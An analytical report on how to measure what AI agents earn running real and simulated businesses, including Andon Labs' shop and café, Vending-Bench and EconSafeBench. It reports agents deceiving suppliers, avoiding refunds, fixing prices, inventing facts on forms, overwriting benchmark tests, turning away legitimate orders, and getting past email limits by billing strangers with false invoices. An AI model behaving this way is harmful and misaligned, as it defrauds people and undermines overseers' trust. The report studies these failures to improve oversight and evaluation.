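Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from agents. Under a loose test, based on small payments of varying size, the share was 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. Under a strict test, which also required activity over several months and either a public registration or more than one seller, it was 0.6%, or about $154,000. Both tests could miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price. Hodge estimates that the agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, so even a seller that received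 all of it would have been a small business.

The number of payments is a poor guide to the money involved. Bitquery, another blockchain data company, analysed a broader set of USDC transfers in August 2026, including ones that people made. Base carried 53.1% of the payments but only 1.4% of the dollars, while another blockchain, Arbitrum, carried 1.9% of the payments and 90% of the dollars.

Figures for what sellers earn are weaker still. On December 5, 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued 30 days of activity at $87,487 across 97,660 services that agents can use, an average of about 90 cents per service. This total is notional because the site multiplies the number of calls to each service by its list price, and calls may have been free, discounted or unpaid.

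The total can also rise without much more trade. The same 30-day measure was $60,342 on November 27. It rose 45% in eight days while the number of calls rose only 9%, so most of the increase came from a higher average list price per call. Sellers set those prices themselves. According to AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, the site has no payment receipts for any service in its catalogue. Even with receipts, the figures would mix services that agents run with ordinary data services that companies sell to agents.

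## Human help and oversight

Some human help can be finished before a trial starts, such as opening the agent's bank account, but other work continues throughout, such as making the coffee in a café. People may also approve purchases, fix mistakes or close sales while the business is running. All of this work affects how much an agent appears to earn, and most of it is never recorded in the business's accounts.

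| Human input | How it can raise measured income | How it can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Provides accounts or a lease the agent couldn't get | Ties the agent to a high rent or a poor location |
| Physical work | Lets the agent sell food and goods | Adds wages, and staff can make mistakes |
| Approving actions | Stops bad purchases and scams | Delays orders and blocks some good ones |
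| Rescuing the agent from errors | Recovers money or restarts a stalled business | Uses paid time |
| Selling or delivering | Wins customers the agent couldn't persuade | Takes a share of the revenue |

The effect also depends on who pays for the help. Suppose an engineer who costs $80 an hour spends an hour repairing a checkout, and the repair saves $50 of profit. If the engineer's employer pays, the agent's cash profit rises by $50, but full-cost profit falls by $30.

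### Who runs Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna manages for Andon Labs, involves most of these kinds of help. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave Luna a corporate card and internet access and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. It monitors the shop through security cameras. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

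Petersson told Fortune that the company's AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers", but people still had plenty to do. NBC News reports that Andon Labs employee Leah Stamm was Luna's main human contact while it set up the shop. Luna booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. the next day before checking that Stamm could be there. It also failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

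In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from 13 days into the trial, Luna responded to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and changed staff schedules without approval, but it turned to its "Board" at Andon Labs when a checkout tool broke. Luna gave these examples but no log, so readers couldn't tell how often people had stepped in.

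### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

In August 2026, Luna decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI manager had fired a person. The lateness sometimes left the shop closed for hours and cost it sales, according to the company's blog post, quoted in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026).

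Luna had written an employee handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

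Luna should not get sole credit for the decision. Barmann thinks the humans seem to have led the agent to it, and Andon Labs admits that it had to remind Luna to act. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs says people intervene only if the agent does something illegal or unethical. The reminder went beyond that policy, because tolerating a late employee is neither.

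The reminder probably helped the shop's income, but the long wait for it hurt it. If each late shift lost the shop $60 in sales (an invented figure), the total loss would be $1,020, and a ten-minute conversation in the first week could have prevented most of it. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He also said the company's oversight was meant to let Luna show what it could do rather than steer it in real time. A company that cared more about profit would have stepped in earlier, so the shop's results may understate what an agent could earn under ordinary supervision.

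### What the shop's balance leaves out

According to Good Morning America, the rent was about $7,500 a month. At that point, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold only $2,000 worth. The founders had told reporters from the start that they didn't expect the shop to make much money.

After five months, the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition. Rent is a simpler explanation, since five months of it comes to $37,500, nearly all of the $38,800 drop.

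However, the balance may not include every cost. If it covered the rent, sales must have paid for almost all the stock, wages and other expenses, which seems unlikely after such a slow start. Luna had also hired three people by the time of the firing, according to Pirate Wires. Andon Labs more likely paid some of the bills separately, which would make the shop's full loss larger.

Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on the shop's products was supposed to cover the rent. If half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, the shop needs to sell $15,000 worth a month just to pay the rent. Andon Labs chose the location, which gave Luna foot traffic but also a sales target that was hard to meet.

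### The café in Stockholm

The Andon café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its manager, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Andon Labs employs the staff here too, and would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay.

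The baristas make the coffee and correct mistakes by their manager, Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's strange orders to its limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the text the model can read, Mona forgets placing it.

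Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the barista Kajetan Grzelczak also persuaded Mona to stop preparing sandwiches in advance, because they spoiled before anyone bought them. Mona once booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver could not get into the building. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby takes care of the cash register and technical problems but seldom visits.

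Grzelczak, who works at the café, says that Mona messages him at all hours of the night and regularly asks him to pay for the café's purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* When he does, he is in effect lending the café money, and its balance makes it look better off than it is until it repays him.

### The café's falling sales

The café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that it had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs. Nextgov/FCW gives a larger starting budget of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000. By June only 18,486 kronor remained, and the café lost another 715 kronor on the morning the reporter visited.

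At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks. Yet the café was still open and unprofitable in November, so Andon Labs probably added money or paid some of the bills. Without that support, the business might have closed in the summer.

Customers had also lost interest. Early on, the café drew 50 to 80 people a day. By November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

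Suppose the café sells nine items in a day at an average of $6, taking in $54. If Mona's tokens also cost $54, nothing is left for ingredients, rent or wages. The café mainly needs more customers, because even if the tokens were free, $54 wouldn't pay a barista for a full shift.

These figures don't measure a single model's ability, because Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 by June to compare how the two managed the business. The company told PYMNTS that the café was a controlled environment for finding AI failures rather than a commercial venture. An owner who wanted a profitable café might have changed the manager or closed the business much sooner.

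### Asking for help that isn't available

Make Me a Million-Bench allowed no human help, but GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times, or about four times per business. A record of these requests is useful because it shows where an agent thinks it needs a person, though not whether it really does. Astra may have asked for help with things it could have done itself, whereas Gemini 4 Neon avoided asking in some cases by inventing a birth date. A low number of requests can therefore be a sign of either skill or recklessness.

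Help might also have been cheap compared with the sales it made possible. Answering Astra's 21 requests at five minutes each would take an hour and 45 minutes, or $70 at $40 an hour. Astra made no sales, but Claude Fable 5.2's sales averaged about $63 each. Two extra sales at that average would have brought in more than the $70, before other expenses. Running the same trial with and without a person to answer requests would show whether help leads to extra sales.

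### The agent that "made" $8,000 a month

Some reports of AI income leave out the people who did most of the work. In 2026, the podcast The Koerner Office featured a claim that an agent had made $8,000 a month on its own. The agent used OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents on a personal computer.

ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) describes a much smaller role for the agent. The agent found possible clients and sent them 350 postcards, which cost about $20 in tokens and $400 in postage. A human salesperson closed all 17 clients, and an existing marketing agency did the work they paid for.

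Neither version is strong evidence. ClawBeat's article is an AI-generated summary of a Medium post by Automation Labs, which was responding to the podcast. The $8,000 is revenue, so it would have to cover the salesperson and the agency before anyone made a profit.

If the details are right, the agent was still useful. The 17 clients paid an average of about $471 a month each, and finding each one cost about $25 in tokens and postage. If all the clients came from that mailing, nearly 5% of the postcards led to a sale. But most business owners would not say the sender of the postcards had earned the whole $8,000.

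### Measuring what the agent adds

A fairer way to assign credit is to compare the business with what would have happened without the agent:

*agent's contribution = income with the agent − income the same people and assets would earn without it*

Income here should mean profit after all costs, since the agent may change spending as well as sales. The example below uses the reported revenue, postage and token costs from the postcard business, and all the other figures are invented. The example assumes that without the agent, the salesperson would send fewer postcards and so find fewer clients.

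| Monthly amount | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| Wages for sales and delivery | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Postage | $400 | $200 |
| Tokens | $20 | $0 |
| Profit | $3,080 | $800 |

The agent contributes $2,280, a little over a quarter of the $8,000. The wages don't affect this figure because the same people are paid the same amount in both cases. If the agent also freed up some of their time, the value of what they did with that time would be part of the agent's contribution.

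The agent's contribution depends heavily on what would have happened without it. If the salesperson would have sent the same postcards and won the same 17 clients, the agent's contribution would be −$20, the cost of its tokens, before counting any time it saved. If the staff would have sat idle on full pay, the business would have lost $4,500, and the agent's contribution would be $7,580.

The rule also can't divide the profit into shares. Suppose the agent would have sold nothing by itself and lost the $420 it spent on postage and tokens. By the same rule, the people's contribution is $3,500, the difference between a $3,080 profit and a $420 loss. Adding the agent's $2,280 gives $5,780, which is more than the $3,080 the business made because sales that needed both the people and the agent are counted twice. An agent can therefore add $2,280 a month to a company's profit even if it would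 lose money on its own.

For Andon Market, the right comparison is less clear. If the alternative was to open no shop, Luna's contribution was a loss of at least $38,800. If the alternative was a human manager with the same lease, Luna's contribution is unknown, because nobody has run that comparison. It could be positive despite the loss, since the manager might have lost more money or cost more to employ.

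Many of the café's first customers came to see its AI manager, Mona. They would not have come otherwise, so their spending counts as the agent's revenue under the rule. That is correct for this café, but the revenue would be a poor forecast for a second or a hundredth café, where an AI manager would no longer be a novelty.

### When oversight pays for itself

Approving an agent's actions takes time, but it can also prevent losses:

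*net value of oversight = losses prevented − cost of reviewing − profit lost to delays and wrongly blocked actions*

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a month, and one in 100 is a mistake that costs an average of $150. A reviewer who catches 80% of these mistakes prevents $240 of losses. At two minutes per purchase and $30 an hour, the reviewing costs $200, leaving a gain of $40. If the review delayed a single order and that cost the business $50 in profit, the gain would become a $10 loss.

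Checking fewer purchases can work better. If the 20 largest purchases account for three-quarters of the expected losses, reviewing only those purchases costs $20 and prevents $180 in losses, for a net gain of $160. In Project Vend, a human approval requirement stopped an agent from reselling MacBooks for $5 each. Preventing one mistake like that could pay for months of routine checks.

Average losses can also understate the value of oversight, because a business with little cash may not survive one large mistake and would then lose all its future income. The same mistake might only reduce a month's profit for a business with plenty of cash.

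Andon Labs is sceptical of relying on human supervision, and its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". There are practical reasons for this view. If Luna makes 50 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them costs about $1,500 a month at $30 an hour, which is a lot for a shop whose early sales came to only $2,000. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may also become inattentive.

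Yet the company uses human oversight where mistakes could be most serious. People reviewed Luna's decision to fire the employee, and a $100,000 cap limits its spending. Neither safeguard takes much time, since dismissals are rare and nobody has to review individual purchases to enforce the cap. This suggests that supervision can be affordable if people focus on the riskiest decisions.

Some of the benefits of oversight go to people outside the business, so its profit doesn't reflect them. When Bottleneck Labs stopped two of its agents early for sending spam and false invoices, it gave up any income they might still have earned but spared other people further spam and false invoices.

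## Income from deception, spam and broken rules

A business's bank balance benefits equally from a $40 sale and from a $40 refund that the business owes but never pays. The customer bears the cost of the missing refund, which appears nowhere in the business's accounts. If an evaluation scores only the balance, an agent can improve its score by lying or breaking a rule whenever:

*money gained > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty*

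An agent that withholds $40 it owes and has a one in 10 chance of a $100 penalty gains $30 on average. In a simulation with no penalty, it gains the full $40. A real business could also lose its customers or its payment account, but these losses often occur only after a short trial has ended.

The agent's instructions can add to the problem. Bottleneck Labs told the agents in its seven-model trial to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Most human employees would assume that the law still applied, but several agents acted as if it didn't.

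### Invoices to strangers

Some of the seven agents' 2,797 emails were spam. For example, Grok 4.5's agent emailed offers to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Bottleneck Labs gives the number of addresses as 373 in one place and about 780 in another. Some recipients told the agent to stop, and one complained publicly about getting roughly three emails a day.

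The Qwen 3.8 agent, which sold checks of software projects, sent free reports to the projects' owners. When its email services limited how much it could send, it switched to invoices, which the payment company delivered. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. Grok's agent got around its email limit the same way and billed strangers $81, bringing the total billed by the two agents to $12,431.

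Qwen's agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that billing the recipients for a more thorough report was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already received a free one. They had not asked for the free report, however, and even accepting a free sample is not the same as placing an order. Unlike an advertisement, an invoice tells people they owe money, and a busy company might pay it without checking.

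Nobody paid the invoices. But they averaged $247, nearly five times what the average agent spent during the trial, so one mistaken payment would probably have ranked Qwen's agent first by balance.

Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's agent after recipients complained about spam, and stopped Grok's after learning what it was doing. It voided all the invoices and disabled the agents' email addresses and associated accounts. This protected the recipients' money, but they had already spent time dealing with the messages. If a person had needed to approve the first invoice, they could have caught the problem before any stranger received one.

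### Lies to suppliers and customers

Agents in Andon Labs' vending simulations have deceived suppliers, customers and rivals. The table draws on the company's posts and on summaries from the website Claude World and from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Dealings with suppliers and customers | Agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied about exclusivity, invented rival quotes, avoided refunds | Organised a price-fixing cartel |
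| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a rival quote | Started every cartel in five Arena runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints | Broke agreements |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories, misrepresented agreed terms | No collusion |
| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | No collusion |
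| Grok 4.7 | Hid duplicate shipments | No collusion |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it was also buying from other suppliers. It got a 40% price cut through this lie, according to Claude World. It placed only one more order with the supplier, so the cut may not have saved it much.

At the end of the year, the same model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay, according to the business magazine Inc. A total saving of $500 would be about 6% of the model's $8,017 final balance.

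Andon Labs found that the newest models in the table, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, all still deceived suppliers in September 2026, and that Grok had made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy. These lies differ in seriousness. Human buyers often bluff about having a better offer, but keeping goods without paying for them is closer to theft.

### Price agreements in the Arena

Competitors who agree to charge more can all earn more at their customers' expense. In one Arena run, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, according to Andon Labs. Opus also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

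Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how often models collude. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten, so the results suggest, but not strongly, that Fable 5 is more likely to do so.

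Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks that awareness of being in a simulation often made such excuses easier. That may be true, but Bottleneck Labs' agents, which sent invoices to real people, also made excuses.

Fable also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy it is to detect the conduct, since a quiet price agreement is harder to spot than fraud. If so, a test that catches only obvious misconduct would make the model look more honest than it is.

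The agents had little reason to fear punishment. Сизов reports that the simulated management answered every complaint with a standard reply and never intervened. In the summer 2026 games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price agreement it had proposed. When Claude Opus 5 matched Sol's lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

### Whether misconduct raises income

Andon Labs' results don't show that the least honest agents earn the most. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its five Arena runs but finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which refused to join any. GPT-6 Sol earned more than Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers.

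Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned much less, but honesty may not be the main reason, since Andon Labs describes failures that had little to do with it. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid honest suppliers roughly twice as much and often left its machine mostly empty.

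Researchers could measure how much a model gains from misconduct by running it with and without enforcement. For example, in one set of runs they could automatically pay every valid refund and block price agreements. The difference in average profit would show how much the model's income depends on breaking those rules.

### Violations that nobody requested

Misconduct can be hard to find among thousands of messages in a long simulation. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a benchmark that mostly tests one economic decision at a time. Its 828 cases give agents jobs such as managing investments, setting wages and pricing goods on an online platform. An agent can commit a violation by breaking a regulation, deceiving someone, discriminating or misusing private information.

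The researchers vary where the pressure to break a rule comes from, while keeping the decision and the rule the same:

- In 258 cases, the agent has a performance goal and nobody asks it to break the rule.
- In 282 cases, the user explicitly asks for the violation.
- In 288 cases, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else, such as a manager or client, pushes for the violation.

Most of the scoring is based on what the agent did rather than how it explained itself. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 an hour and the agent has to reduce labour costs. If it calls the hiring tool with a wage of $14.50, the software compares that number with the minimum and records a violation, even if the agent's message promises to follow the law.

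A language model judges the kinds of deception that depend on wording, such as leaving out a disclosure. It agreed with people on 89.1% of a sample of 92 decisions. It did worst on understatements, where it tended to miss violations, so the benchmark may underestimate how often agents mislead people this way.

The main measure is:

*violation rate = actions that broke the rule ÷ actions taken*

All eight models broke some rules. GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate, 8.5%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest, 40.6%. The table shows how the source of pressure affected five of the models, along with the average for all eight.

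| Model | Performance goal only | User asks | Someone else pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Average of all eight | 17.6% | 27.9% | 24.8% |

On average, the models broke rules most often when a user asked them to, but the opposite happened in one group of cases, which limited how much of a risky investment the agent could hold. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when users asked them to, but two did so in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a target return to meet. An explicit request may draw a model's attention to the rule in a way that a profit target doesn't. Bottleneck Labs hadn't asked for false invoices either, so a safety test that used only harmful requests could have missed the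 problem.

A model that follows one kind of rule may still break another. GLM-5 never discriminated in these tests but misused private information in 41.7% of its actions in the privacy cases, the highest rate of any model.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with memory, raising the performance target over time in one version and keeping it fixed in another. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose. An agent running a real business could face the same pressure as its cash ran out, so one that follows the rules in its first week may break them later.

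The models tested were well behind the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. EconSafeBench also measures violations rather than profit, so it cannot show how much income an agent would lose by following the rules.

### When caution turns customers away

An agent can also follow a rule too strictly. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because of Make Me a Million-Bench's 24-hour delivery rule. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon made the opposite mistake by promising customers things it did not yet have.

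Suppose a Santa visit sells for $150 and the actor charges $100. If an agent refuses the order, the business loses $50 in profit and the customer has to look elsewhere. If the agent takes the money but can't find an actor, it has to refund the $150, and a family may be left without a Santa on the day of the party. The broken promise does more harm, but unnecessary refusals could cost a business more in total if they are much more common.

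A business can honestly promise something it doesn't yet have. Many shops take orders before buying the goods, which is reasonable if they have a reliable supplier and tell the customer about any uncertainty. Neon made only one sale, so its promises brought in little money.

An agent that refused every order would have a perfect conduct record in an evaluation that counted only violations. EconSafeBench partly addresses this by excluding cases where the agent takes no action from the violation rate and reporting them separately. But an agent that acts in 20 of 100 cases and breaks the rule twice still has the same 10% violation rate as one that acts in all 100 and breaks it ten times. Evaluators need to know how many acceptable actions each agent refused as well as how often it broke the rules.

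### Three scoring rules

Researchers could subtract the harm from an agent's profit, disqualify the run, or report conduct separately. This invented example shows how the choice can change the ranking:

| Agent | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm | Result with disqualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | $500 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Deceptive seller | $900 | $300 | $600 | Disqualified |
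| Agent that refuses every order | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Subtracting the harm from an agent's income accounts for losses that the agent would otherwise leave to other people, and a $3,500 theft lowers the total more than an unpaid $3.50 refund does. This works well when the amount is clear, as with an unpaid refund or a supplier's bill.

Other harms are much harder to price. If each of the 2,797 emails wasted 30 seconds of someone's time, the total would be about 23 hours, or $700 at $30 an hour. If each of Qwen's 50 invoices took ten minutes to deal with, the harm would be $250 at the same rate, but the agent had tried to collect $12,350. Researchers would have to decide whether to charge the agent for the harm it did or the harm it attempted.

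Subtraction also lets an agent profit from misconduct if the gains from it are large enough. The deceptive seller in the table still finishes $100 ahead of the honest one. If researchers catch only half of an agent's lies, they need to deduct twice the harm caused by each lie they find for the average deduction to be correct.

Disqualification avoids the need to set a dollar penalty for fraud. A real platform might also close the account of a seller who sends false invoices. But one small lie can void a year of otherwise useful results, and longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each message, about 95% of runs with 3,000 messages would end in disqualification. Researchers could disqualify agents only for a short list of serious violations, but agents might then commit more of the violations that aren't on the list.

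A disqualified run has to rank below every run that followed the rules, including those that made a loss. Counting it as zero would have placed it above all 15 loss-making businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench.

Reporting income and misconduct separately preserves the most information. Readers can see, for example, that an agent made $900 and deceived three customers, then decide whether they would use it. In its account of Fable 5, Andon Labs discusses performance and alignment under separate headings, so readers can learn that the model earned less than Opus 4.7 and deceived a supplier.

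With separate reporting, people may look only at the ranking. The Andon Labs leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 ranks models by bank balance, so someone who reads only the ranking won't learn which models lied to suppliers. Separate reporting also leaves the agent's incentive unchanged if its instructions mention only the balance. It is the best of the three rules for measuring earning capability if the agent's instructions include the conduct rules and the main results table shows violations and refused orders next to profit.

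## Designing a realistic evaluation

An earning trial needs guidance on testing agents and on experimenting with the public, and the two come from different fields. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, leaves agents out of its scope because scaffolds, reliability and test environments raise extra problems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft, but that draft is about benchmarks. A later NIST draft does cover agents and, according to ANSI (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests.

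*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) is the closest guide to running a business trial. It describes a test in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. It recommends that evaluators state what they are measuring, record human help, publish logs, monitor the agent live, rehearse the trial and report its cost.

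### A protocol for a live trial

Applied to a business, that advice leads to eight steps:

1. Write down the claim, the main measure and the number of businesses before anyone sees a result.
2. Open the accounts and make a small payment from each one.
3. Decide what human help the agent can have, and who pays for it.
4. Choose the market, the starting dates and the length of the trial.
5. Put the conduct rules in the agent's instructions.
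6. Rehearse everything up to the first real customer.
7. Run the trial with live monitoring, and log every cost.
8. Publish every run, including those that people stopped.

The claim being evaluated has to include its conditions, such as "Given $1,000, no human help after launch, and working bank, payment and advertising accounts, this agent will on average make a profit after all costs within 90 days by selling to strangers." A trial could show that this claim is false. "AI can run a business" is much harder to test because it doesn't specify the accounts, the time or the measure of profit.

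The rules on human help need the most thought. In the App Store trial, people had to step in five times. Four times the cause was Apple's rules or a software crash, and once the agent had lost track of a login it already had. A ban on help would have turned all five into failures. However, Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this. A business trial could instead provide help with legally required steps for free and charge the agent a fixed rate, such as $40 an hour, for all other help. The agent would then have a reason to ask only when the help was worth the price.

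All the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench opened in the same holiday week. Spreading the launches over several months would make the results less dependent on one season and stop dozens of agents from bidding against each other for the same advertisements. Each business could run for 90 days, followed by 30 days for late refunds.

An evaluation should break down costs as well as report the total. The App Store trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent handed these checks to other agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Over 90 days, that saving would come to about $69,000 per business.

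The rehearsal should include a search for ways to score well without earning anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could overwrite the test files in SWE-Lancer and score 100% without completing a job. In a business trial, an agent could buy from itself, as Grok's agent did when it paid itself $5. Researchers should check that every buyer is independent of the agent.

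Evaluators can use logs to find out why a business earned what it did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend recording everything the agent receives, each action it takes and how the evaluators score the result. They read the logs of an airline customer-service benchmark and found that the benchmark's faulty tasks had led to the agents' reliability being understated by nearly 50%.

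### Doing nothing, a simple script and a person

The simplest control is the null strategy of doing nothing, which can be surprisingly hard to beat. In the airline section of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. Some of the requests were impossible, and leaving the booking unchanged counted as success. In a business trial, an agent that does nothing keeps its starting money, minus any account fees.

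Researchers can compare the agent with a scripted business to test whether its decisions improve on a fixed routine. The script might put one product on a standard website, spend $10 a day on advertising, and stop after spending $100 without a sale. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used a similar control, comparing research agents with an automatic search for better settings. Researchers can also run the script with the product the agent chose, to tell whether the agent picked a good product, managed the business well, or both.

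Human baselines are common in AI evaluation, but researchers often describe them poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Human baselines appeared in 49 of them, and only one stated how much time the participants had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A report on a business trial needs the same details, because an experienced online seller and a student would set very different baselines.

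"The same time" can also mean either the same trial period or the same number of working hours. In a 77-hour trial, an agent can work the whole time, while a person might work for 30 hours. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI or a human persuader during the same sessions, and one version limited the AI's output. A business trial could similarly include agents that work only as many hours as the people do, to separate the effect of better decisions from that of longer hours.

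Human baselines are expensive, which may explain why none of the online trials included one. Paying someone $40 an hour for 30 hours of work costs $1,200, while inference cost about $400 per agent in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial. But without a human baseline, nobody can test Petersson's remark to Fortune that humans could hardly improve on the office shop.

### What 15 losses can show

Andon Labs published the result of every business in Make Me a Million-Bench, so readers can judge how reliable the ranking is. The standard deviation in this table measures how much each model's five results vary around their average.

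| Model | Losses, smallest to largest | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | $64 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | $134 | $171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | $273 | $73 |

The standard error estimates how far the gap between two averages would typically move if the models started new sets of businesses:

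*standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)*

Here *s* is a model's standard deviation and *n* is its number of businesses. Astra lost $113 less than Fable on average, with a standard error of about $88. The 95% confidence interval runs from $325 less to about $100 more, so Astra's lead could easily be luck. Astra's lead over Neon is $167, with a standard error of $54 and a 95% confidence interval of about $40 to $290. Fable's $54 lead over Neon is smaller than its standard error of $83.

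A permutation test, which shuffles the results between two models, does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. There are 252 ways to divide ten businesses into two groups of five. For Astra and Fable, 64 of those divisions (25%) produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For Astra and Neon, only four do (1.6%). Because there are three pairs of models to compare, a cautious reader would triple the 1.6% to about 5%. Astra probably lost less than Neon, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

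Both methods assume the businesses are independent, which is doubtful because they all ran in the same week and each model may have repeated the same mistakes in all five of its businesses. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than either method estimates. Even a statistically significant result would show only that one model lost less money over three days, and Astra did so mostly by spending less.

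The number of businesses needed for a clearer comparison follows from the spread:

*businesses per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²*

The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* dollars. For a $100 difference and the spread of Astra and Fable, the formula gives about 30 businesses per model. Detecting a $50 difference would take about 120.

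These numbers are rough because two businesses account for most of the spread. Without Astra's $254 loss and Fable's $503 loss, the formula would give two businesses per model instead of 30. Such a large change shows that five businesses are too few to estimate the spread reliably, though it would not be legitimate to remove bad results to save money. Researchers could start with ten businesses per model, then use the combined spread to recalculate how many are needed, without looking at which model is ahead.

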